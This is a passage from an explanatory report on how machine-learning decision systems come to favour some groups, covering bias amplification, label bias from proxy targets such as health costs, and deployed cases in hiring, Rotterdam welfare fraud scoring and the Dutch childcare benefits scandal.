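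In the hiring firm's model, the weak features might be schools, postcodes and hobbies. If most of the features common in group B point slightly towards "no", a model that overweights all of them will reject too many people from group B. Leino and colleagues did not test this kind of case directly, but they cite an earlier study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Black and white people appeared about equally often in the basketball pictures, but of the pictures a model labelled as basketball, 78% included black people and only 44% included white people.

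### Too few examples of a small group

*BRIDGE the Gap* shows that when training minimises average error, a group's influence on the model at each step is proportional to its share of the data. The paper uses written answers from a California science test, fewer than 1% of which came from English learners with top scores. A scoring model therefore learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils. It can also pick up differences in how the two groups write. Given two answers with the same score, one from each group, a simple classifier could identify the English learner's about 80% of the time.

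The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained their models on only 1% of the training data, to imitate the shortage of examples on smaller tests. On all five questions, the models widened the gap in top scores by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, a small increase of 3.4% to 9.0% relative to the gap already in the data.

*BRIDGE the Gap* also splits amplification into the part due to undeserved high scores and the part due to undeserved low ones. In the hiring firm's model, wrongful invitations and wrongful rejections each account for 4 of the 8 points added to the gap. An auditor can use the split to see whether a model is too generous to one group, too harsh on the other, or both. For the science test, the paper gives theoretical reasons to expect both but reports only the total.

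If scarcity is the cause, more examples should reduce amplification. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners reduced average amplification on four of the five questions, though one of those reductions was tiny. On the fifth question, it rose slightly. Results varied a good deal between training runs.

A small share of the training data does not always lead to unfair scores. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined a language model trained on 480 essays. The model scored writers with some first languages higher or lower than their official results warranted, but the number of training essays from each language group did not explain these differences. Korean speakers had written 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet the model's errors for the two groups went in opposite directions. The correlation across all 11 language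 groups was −0.43, the reverse of what we would expect if scarcity caused the bias, and it was not statistically significant. With only 11 groups, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Easy clues, model size and training time

These causes are hard to separate in real datasets, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias they could adjust. They took standard collections of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or negative class. They then turned some images into photographic negatives and treated the inverted and normal images as two groups. In a typical experiment, they inverted 20% of the positive class and 80% of the negative class. This made inversion a strong but imperfect clue to the class, although it had nothing to do with what the picture showed.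 They trained image-recognition networks to predict the class, repeated each experiment at least 20 times, and measured the results with Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric.

Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data, until the bias was almost total and had little room to increase. Measured amplification was zero when the data were unbiased, but this is weak evidence because the directional metric doesn't detect amplification in balanced data.

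Amplification was high in small networks, lower in medium-sized ones and higher again in large ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it can't learn much else, whereas a large one can learn the objects and still use inversion to become more confident. Accuracy rose steadily with size, so it was a poor guide to amplification. Amplification also fell and then rose as regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, got stronger. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would miss it.

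Amplification followed the opposite pattern as the amount of training data grew, first rising and then falling. With very little data, the networks probably failed to learn the bias. This is compatible with the findings about English learners, because here the two groups of images were the same size.

Amplification also changed greatly during training. Early on, the networks became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but did very badly on those that broke it, because they were using inversion as a shortcut. As they learned to recognise the objects, accuracy rose and amplification fell, though amplification increased slightly towards the end. A developer who stops training early to save money could therefore release a model while it still relies heavily on group membership.

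Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive some of these effects mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, but they define bias differently, as the gap between two groups in a model's error on new data. They divide the gap for a single model trained on both groups by the gap between two separate models, each trained on one group, and count any ratio above 1 as amplification. Suppose the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and the single model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, so the ratio is 2.

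One explanation comes from a simplified neural network whose behaviour can be calculated exactly. If the network has more adjustable parameters than training examples, it generally amplifies bias, and longer training increases the amplification up to a point. This can happen even when the two groups in the data are equally large. The effect is especially strong when the number of input features is close to the number of examples. Simulations closely matched the calculations.

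In the image experiments, small networks and early training produced a lot of amplification, while in the theory, small models tend to reduce bias and short training leaves it about the same. Both can be true because the experiments and the theory measure bias differently. A barely trained network may base most of its answers on inversion and still make about as many mistakes in one group as in the other. Whether a developer should choose a smaller model or stop training sooner therefore depends on which problem matters more. Neither study tested language models.

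### When a model does not amplify

A well-calibrated model does not enlarge the gap in its data if people use its probabilities without rounding them. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the best possible score has the same gap as the recorded outcomes. Drawing answers at random in proportion to those probabilities also preserves the gap on average.

If a model has to give its single most likely answer, it amplifies bias only slightly when the evidence is strong. In the formula of Leino and colleagues, a class that makes up 75% of cases gets 75.2% of the predictions if the two classes are 4 standard deviations apart. If both classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier doesn't overpredict either, however weak the evidence is.

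Having enough training data from the smaller group also helps. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no bias against English learners, and no distortion of the gap between groups, when a model was trained on about 1,000 or about 30,000 of those students' answers. It found possible problems with about 200. These figures come from scoring short science answers and may not hold for other tasks.

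Bias can even shrink if a person's group is harder to recognise than what the model has to predict. Hall and colleagues swapped the roles in their experiment, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects became the groups. Early in training, the network's predictions were less biased than the data. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks reduced bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated.

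In the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, a shared model with fewer parameters than training examples usually has a smaller gap in errors between groups than separate models for each group would, and strong regularisation leaves the gap about the same. Sharing a model can help a group whose records are poor. The researchers gave wrong labels to 5% of a set of red handwritten digits and 25% of a set of green ones, then trained image networks on them. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green ones.

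## How can the choice of what to predict build a bias in?

A model can predict its target without exaggeration and still favour one group, because the choice of target can itself favour that group. Choosing the target is the core of problem formulation, the work of turning a goal into a prediction task. Passi and Barocas (2019) argue in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that a project's fairness often depends as much on this work as on the finished model.

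### Choices before training

The goal itself can favour a group. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant would need to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university divides a $20,000 scholarship, which could pay a poor student's full tuition, among four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university gains $240,000 over four years. Passi and Barocas report that such strategies have increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones. A more accurate model would only make the strategy more effective.

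The choice of population determines whose cases a model can learn from. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed a data scientist who had built a model to find clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project. A gap like this could also favour one group over another, because if doctors are slower to order tests for one group, the records will contain fewer of its cases.

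Employers who want "good" sales staff might predict sales figures, because a quality such as being personable is hard to measure. Passi and Barocas describe several ways such a target can disadvantage a group. The group may really sell less, or the firm may record its sales less accurately. The available data may also predict sales less well for that group, so its members suffer more errors. An employer could even pick a target because it correlates with race or gender, and this motive would be hard to prove if the target looked neutral. Similarly, a tax office choosing returns to audit could predict either whether a return understates the tax due or by how much.

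Often nobody has recorded the quality that matters, so the model has to predict a proxy. Police data, for example, contain arrests but not undetected crimes. In hiring and university admissions, developers often use past decisions as a proxy for applicants' true quality, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. The invented firm that copied its recruiters did the same. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examines four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital that uses them to decide who needs follow-up care treats return visits as a proxy for need, but return visits also depend on insurance, willingness to seek care and what local hospitals can offer.

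A model's inputs can favour a group even if they look harmless. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they show that a person uses a lot of health care. A model with such inputs may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

Finally, someone has to decide what a score will trigger and who will act on it. People can respond differently to the same kind of score. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, judges read written scenarios about defendants, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. With the estimate, the probability of a jail sentence fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones.

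### A clinic with two groups of patients

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two groups are equally ill. In each group, 100 patients have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to ten. The clinic spends $1,000 a year per condition on patients from group A but only $700 on patients from group B, perhaps because they live further away and come in less often. It wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Because it has good spending records, it trains a model to predict each patient's costs next year, and the model predicts them perfectly.

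If the clinic has 500 places, it takes everyone with a predicted cost of $7,000 or more. Patients from group A reach that figure with seven conditions and get 400 places, while patients from group B need ten conditions and get only 100. Selecting patients by number of conditions would have given each group 250 places.

| Places | By predicted cost: group A | By predicted cost: group B | By need: group A | By need: group B |
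|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

With only 200 places, a 30% difference in spending excludes everyone in group B, because the 200 most expensive patients all come from group A. The effect is milder when the clinic can take half of its patients.

The clinic's problem is label bias: the relation between the proxy (cost) and the thing it stands for (need) differs between groups. It shows up as a mismatch at equal scores. If *R* is the score, *C* the proxy, *Y* the true quantity, and *a* and *b* the groups, then

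$$E[C \mid R, a] = E[C \mid R, b] \quad \text{but} \quad E[Y \mid R, a] \neq E[Y \mid R, b]$$

where *E* stands for an average. Patients with a score of $7,000 cost the clinic $7,000 whichever group they belong to, but those from group A have seven conditions and those from group B have ten. If the clinic underspent on everyone by the same proportion, costs would still rank patients correctly and the proxy would do no harm.

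This model shows no bias amplification relative to its training data, but it gives one of two equally ill groups four times as many places as the other.

### An algorithm that predicted health costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in one of the largest commercial risk tools in American health care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

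The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. Developers normally keep an algorithm's inputs, scores and target secret, but the researchers had all three. They also had the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health.

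Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the black patients were less healthy. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

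The two results fit together because black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and child care, and on distrust and discrimination in health care. Their data do not show how much each contributes.

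To estimate how many places black patients were losing, the researchers simulated a fairer selection without training a new model. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised black patients' share of those above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the problem, not the effect of a remedy, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

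The researchers then tested how much the target matters by training three models that differed only in what they predicted. They looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
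| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly changed the selected patients' share of avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays. Since care management works mainly by preventing those visits and stays, even a hospital that cares only about money would lose little by making the switch. Such a hospital would do better still by predicting avoidable costs directly, which would also select more black patients than predicting total costs.

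In a separate experiment, the algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The 84% is the drop in excess illness at equal scores, and it does not mean that black patients' share of places rose to 46.5%. According to a summary that *Science* published with the article, dropping costs as a proxy "eliminates the racial bias", which is more than either experiment showed.

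Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, developed the product, Impact Pro, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement to Ledford (2019) for *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms*, a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

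The hospital's records show that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a future version, but there seems to be no public report that Optum released one. The wider practice has continued. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on work with dozens of organisations and concluded that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health care system. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024)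 still described medical spending as a common target for algorithms that select patients for extra care.

### When more information does harm

The model in the invented clinic could predict costs perfectly only because it had some input that separated the two groups, such as last year's costs. If it had only the number of conditions, its best estimate for everyone would be the average, $850 per condition. It would be wrong about every patient's costs but would rank patients exactly by need, and could divide the 500 places equally.

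Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $\hat{Y}_X$ be the best prediction of the proxy from some basic inputs *X*, and let $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ be the best prediction after the developer adds another input, *Z*. *Y* is still the true quantity. Then

$$E\left[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2\right]-E\left[(\hat{Y}_{X}-Y)^2\right] \geq -2\,E\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y \mid X)\right]$$

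The left side is the increase in error in predicting the true quantity when the developer adds *Z*. The covariance on the right is negative if, among people with the same basic inputs, the fuller model tends to give higher predictions to those whose true quantity is lower. Then adding *Z* must make the model worse at predicting the true quantity, even though it improves predictions of the proxy.

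Their main example is two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer of them and is less likely to offend again. But the same policing makes another arrest more likely. Information about neighbourhood would therefore improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

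This argument depends on neighbourhood having little effect of its own on offending. Nobody can observe offending directly, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they had to simulate who reoffended. Including neighbourhood improved or worsened the predictions depending on the relationship they assumed. A developer has to judge that relationship from knowledge of policing, because it cannot be determined from the arrest data.

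Health data allow a better test, because they include measures of illness. Obermeyer's team had released a synthetic version of the hospital data to protect patients' privacy, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models to predict costs. One model used 150 inputs. The other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it selected more black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A developer who cannot get a better target may therefore still be able to reduce label bias by removing inputs.

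At least one developer of risk scores, Milliman, deliberately leaves out past costs. It says that including them could inflate the scores of people who use a lot of care because their treatment is poor, not because they are especially ill (Milliman, 2020).

### How data scientists settle on a target

Costs are a convenient target because insurers already record them, and this kind of convenience often determines what a system is built to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on the six months that one of its two authors spent in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

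The staff disagreed about what lead quality meant, but eventually defined it as whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person. Predicting this required data on dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, but the company had them for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the task became predicting who scored above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies": a dealer's willingness to lend stood in for lead quality, a credit score stood in for that willingness, and being above or below 500 stood in for the score.

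The change of target affected who might get a loan. Matching people to dealers would have given most applicants some chance, but it would have repeated whatever preferences the dealers already had. The cut-off would have excluded people with scores below 500, even if dealers had financed similar people before, but it might have led dealers to consider people they would previously have ignored. Passi and Barocas think neither version is clearly fairer, and the staff never explicitly discussed the question. They focused on the available data, the price of buying more and the model's accuracy, which was barely better than chance for scores near 500. The company eventually halted the project.

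Guerdan and colleagues found similar improvisation when they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The data scientists mostly started from existing data and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, whereas textbooks on measurement recommend defining a concept before collecting data to measure it. Guerdan and colleagues call this improvisation "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand.

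Some data scientists borrowed a target from earlier projects, such as whether a student's college grades would average above 3.0. Others combined several records. One tried to measure students' "academic work ethic" as the difference between their actual grades and the grades their test scores predicted. Students with low scores on this measure were more likely to drop out, and the data scientist noticed that they were also more willing to copy homework. But a student with a job after school, or with unusually strict teachers, could also have lower grades than expected. If such circumstances are more common in one group, the measure will underestimate that group's work ethic.

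A target can also change because the first choice is hard to predict. One interviewee modelling the complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney function for this reason. Another used pupils' performance in an early software lesson in place of reading tests, which only a few schools could supply, and checked it against the tests that were available. A third worked with vets to define diseases in animal records and went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections.

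The interviewees cared about validity, or whether their targets measured the intended concept. One objected to using the length of a hospital visit as a sign of how ill someone is, because it also depends on staffing and crowding. But interviewees weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and ease of use in other places, and Guerdan and colleagues found that they were more flexible about validity than about accuracy. One interviewee would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Validity has no comparable single measure, so a doubtful target is easier to accept than a low accuracy score. The researchers recruited a small sample from their professional contacts and did not measure whether the resulting models were biased.

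### Why ordinary validation misses the fault

Developers usually validate a model by holding back some records and checking how well it predicts them. This can reveal that the model has learned the training data too closely, but not that the proxy is bad, because the held-back records contain the same proxy. When the training and test labels contain the same errors, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". If the hiring firm tests its model on recruiters' decisions left out of training, a high score shows only that the model can imitate recruiters.

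The health-cost algorithm would have passed several ordinary tests. It predicted costs well, and about equally accurately for black and white patients. A comparison of selection rates would even have suggested that it favoured black patients, who made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. But black patients were so much sicker on average that their share should have been far higher. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well costs were predicted when it compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying, correctly, that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", but this did not answer the criticism.

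A fairness test on the wrong target can favour the worse model. In the invented clinic, the model that uses only the number of conditions overestimates costs for group B and underestimates them for group A, so it fails a test of calibration on costs. The model that predicts costs perfectly passes the same test but gives group B only 100 of the 500 places.

To find label bias, auditors need another measure of what the proxy is supposed to represent. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they had medical records as well as insurance claims. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting better data on a small sample if doing so for everyone would cost too much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible targets when data are limited. It used records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available,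 to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method still requires someone to propose the alternative targets and obtain the records.

Expert judgement can be a poor standard too. Slides from the National Academies describe a gap in knee pain between patients whose X-rays doctors had graded as equally severe. An algorithm trained to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays alone accounted for much of the gap, which suggests that the cause was at least partly in the knee and that the doctors' grades had missed it. An algorithm trained to copy those grades would have repeated the error.

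Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy, because it counts only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed. In the hospital data, black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), although they were sicker. Their records may have missed more illness, in which case the true gap in health was larger than the study measured. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's opinion, but they are available only for patients who come in.

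## What have deployed decision systems been shown to do?

Few organisations give outsiders the kind of data that exposed the bias in the health-cost algorithm (scores, targets and later outcomes), so evidence about other deployed systems is patchier. It comes from official inquiries, auditors, journalists and one hiring company that shared its records. Some of these systems learned from past decisions, some relied on an assumption about people, and some were used to carry out an intention that an employer or government already had. Several fit more than one of these descriptions.

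### Learning from the current workforce

The hiring company pymetrics screens job applicants with online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The more an applicant plays like the employees, the higher the score. The standard cut-off is 0.5, and on average 58.2% of a position's applicants score above it and are recommended. A typical position attracts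 about 2,400 applications, so a hiring manager is unlikely to look at applicants who aren't recommended.

The models therefore predict resemblance to the present workforce, which is a proxy for being good at the job. If an employer's past hiring favoured one group, and that group tends to play the games differently, a model could favour that group even without data on anyone's race. The vendor, pymetrics, aimed to prevent this by debiasing each model it produced. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training did include a constraint against adverse impact.

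Adverse impact here means an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference in selection rates. Researchers at pymetrics found no adverse impact when they pooled all the company's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in pooled data, where the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani's team also tested every position for which enough applicants had reported their race.

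| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Pooling results across jobs can hide such differences because an advantage in one job offsets a disadvantage in another. A vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

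The 82 positions attracted a disproportionate number of black applicants and received 25.9% of all applications from black people. About 31% of black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If the models had recommended every group in the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

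These counts are corrected for the false positives that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on black applicants rises from 82 to 136. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect this makes their totals too low, because they excluded positions with fewer than 30 reports. People who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

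The study doesn't explain why the debiasing fell short. One possibility is that a model balanced on the profiles available during training became unbalanced when a different mix of people applied. The study also doesn't compare the models' results with the racial make-up of the employees they were trained on, so it doesn't establish that the disparities came from the existing workforces, though that is plausible.

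The hiring study can't show whether the models increased bias, because it doesn't measure how recruiters would have treated the same applicants. Yet in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary published in May 2026, the researchers wrote that the tools "increase racial bias". The study also doesn't measure applicants' ability, and even a flawless model can produce a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 when base rates differ between groups. The study does show that, in about a tenth of the positions tested, black applicants faced a disparity large enough to prompt an investigation under US guidelines, despite the vendor's efforts to prevent it.

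Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained a résumé tool, which it later abandoned, on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence that a model can learn bias from past hiring data, but not that the tool harmed applicants.

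### How one error becomes many refusals

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, they create an algorithmic monoculture. Hiring is moving in that direction. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used software from one vendor, HireVue.

Suppose five employers each have their own screening model, and each model independently rejects one in five able applicants by mistake. If able people apply to all five employers, only about 1 in 3,000 of them will get five rejections. If the employers share one model, 1 in 5 will. Able applicants get an average of one mistaken rejection each in both cases, but with the shared model the same fifth of them get all the mistaken rejections.

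In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one company. Even models that differed used much the same evidence, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application a person made through pymetrics during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Some people would have such bad luck even if every decision were independent. For *k* positions, that baseline is

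$$P_{baseline} = \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the share of applicants whom position *j* accepts. If four positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data, independent decisions would leave about 3% of people with four rejections. Among the people who actually applied to four positions, 10% had none accepted. The researchers calculated the baseline from each position's real selection rate, and observed rejections exceeded it at every number of applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got ten rejections, although only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 20 people.

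For contrast, the researchers examined an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which left no weak candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so careful recruiters working separately would often turn down the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people the models rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Some of the excess could therefore reflect agreement about ability instead of shared error.

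The researchers also tested whether rejected applicants might have been applying for the wrong jobs. They had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of past applicants, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone got recommendations from at least 52 models. In a more realistic version of the test, people applied only to positions linked through shared applicants to the ones they had actually applied for. They then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Few people apply that widely through one vendor, since 84% of the real applicants had made only one application.

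### Past investigations in Rotterdam

From about 2018 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the top 10%. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) explains that the model had learned from known cases of fraud. Like the arrest records used in predictive policing, these cases partly reflect where investigators had looked.

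The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' opinions of a person's perseverance and ability to cope with pressure. Age had the most influence. On a scale where age counted for 100, the time since the city had imposed a language requirement counted for 15, a mother's age at the birth of her first child and the number of children for 11 each, and being a woman for 10. In 2021 the city removed sex and the language variables, but kept the number of children and the age at first birth. Van Schie and colleagues argue that these inputs reflect old Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare, especially suspicion of migrant mothers, and that an informed reader of the list could have spotted the danger before launch.

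The news organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's fraud detection model and tested it on invented profiles and anonymised data, which revealed differences in treatment that a list of inputs can't show. The profiles with the highest risk scores included a financially struggling mother who was not Dutch, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. According to the city's own documents, the model was "little better than random sampling" at finding fraud. Such a model can still burden one group by directing investigations towards it, while the city gains almost nothing.

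Rotterdam's independent auditors, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned about the model in 2021. Their report, *gekleurde technologie*, identified low literacy as a proxy that could produce biased results and found the safeguards insufficient, but it did not measure any disparity. According to an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the city replied that the model estimated a risk and did not detect fraud. That is accurate, but a high score could still lead to an investigation.

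The tests on profiles provide good evidence of bias against migrant mothers. The claim that this bias came from past investigations is a reasonable inference. It is unknown whether the model increased the earlier bias, partly because, according to the auditors, the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for a similar task.

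### Nationality and childcare benefits

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some had to repay thousands of euros. It had paid parents an allowance in advance and checked their claims later. The scandal involved an assumption about foreigners and a political intention to be tough on fraud.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the benefits office had used the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes a model that the office had used since 2013. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest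 scores went to staff, who could withhold payment and ask for documents but could not see the reasons for a score.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority confirmed that the indicator was used from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said its use dated back to 2013. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score but could not produce a high score alone. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. A foreign parent's right to the allowance depended on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority concluded that the use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

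Amnesty International inferred that the designers, developers or users had assumed that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud or crime (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The model is only partial evidence of that assumption. Someone gave it nationality as an indicator, but past applications determined the indicator's weight, and it was dropped in 2018 when retraining showed that it no longer helped prediction. The manual searches are stronger evidence. In 2013 an employee requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality to look for organised fraud, and in two fraud investigations staff requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority judged the use of nationality in these investigations discriminatory too.

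The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the effects on parents, using data on all childcare allowances in 2014 and 2018. In 2014 the tax office was twice as likely to refuse automatic payment to parents with foreign roots as to parents of Dutch descent, and eight times as likely to select them for further checks, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022). The average difference across all forms of supervision was smaller, up to two times, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

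These figures don't isolate the effect of the nationality indicator. "Foreign roots" includes many Dutch citizens, whom the model counted as Dutch, and the authority could not verify that the indicator was in use as early as 2014. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the Institute had found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, which the benefits office would have to disprove in each individual complaint. It also said that it had not analysed why some backgrounds were more common among the victims.

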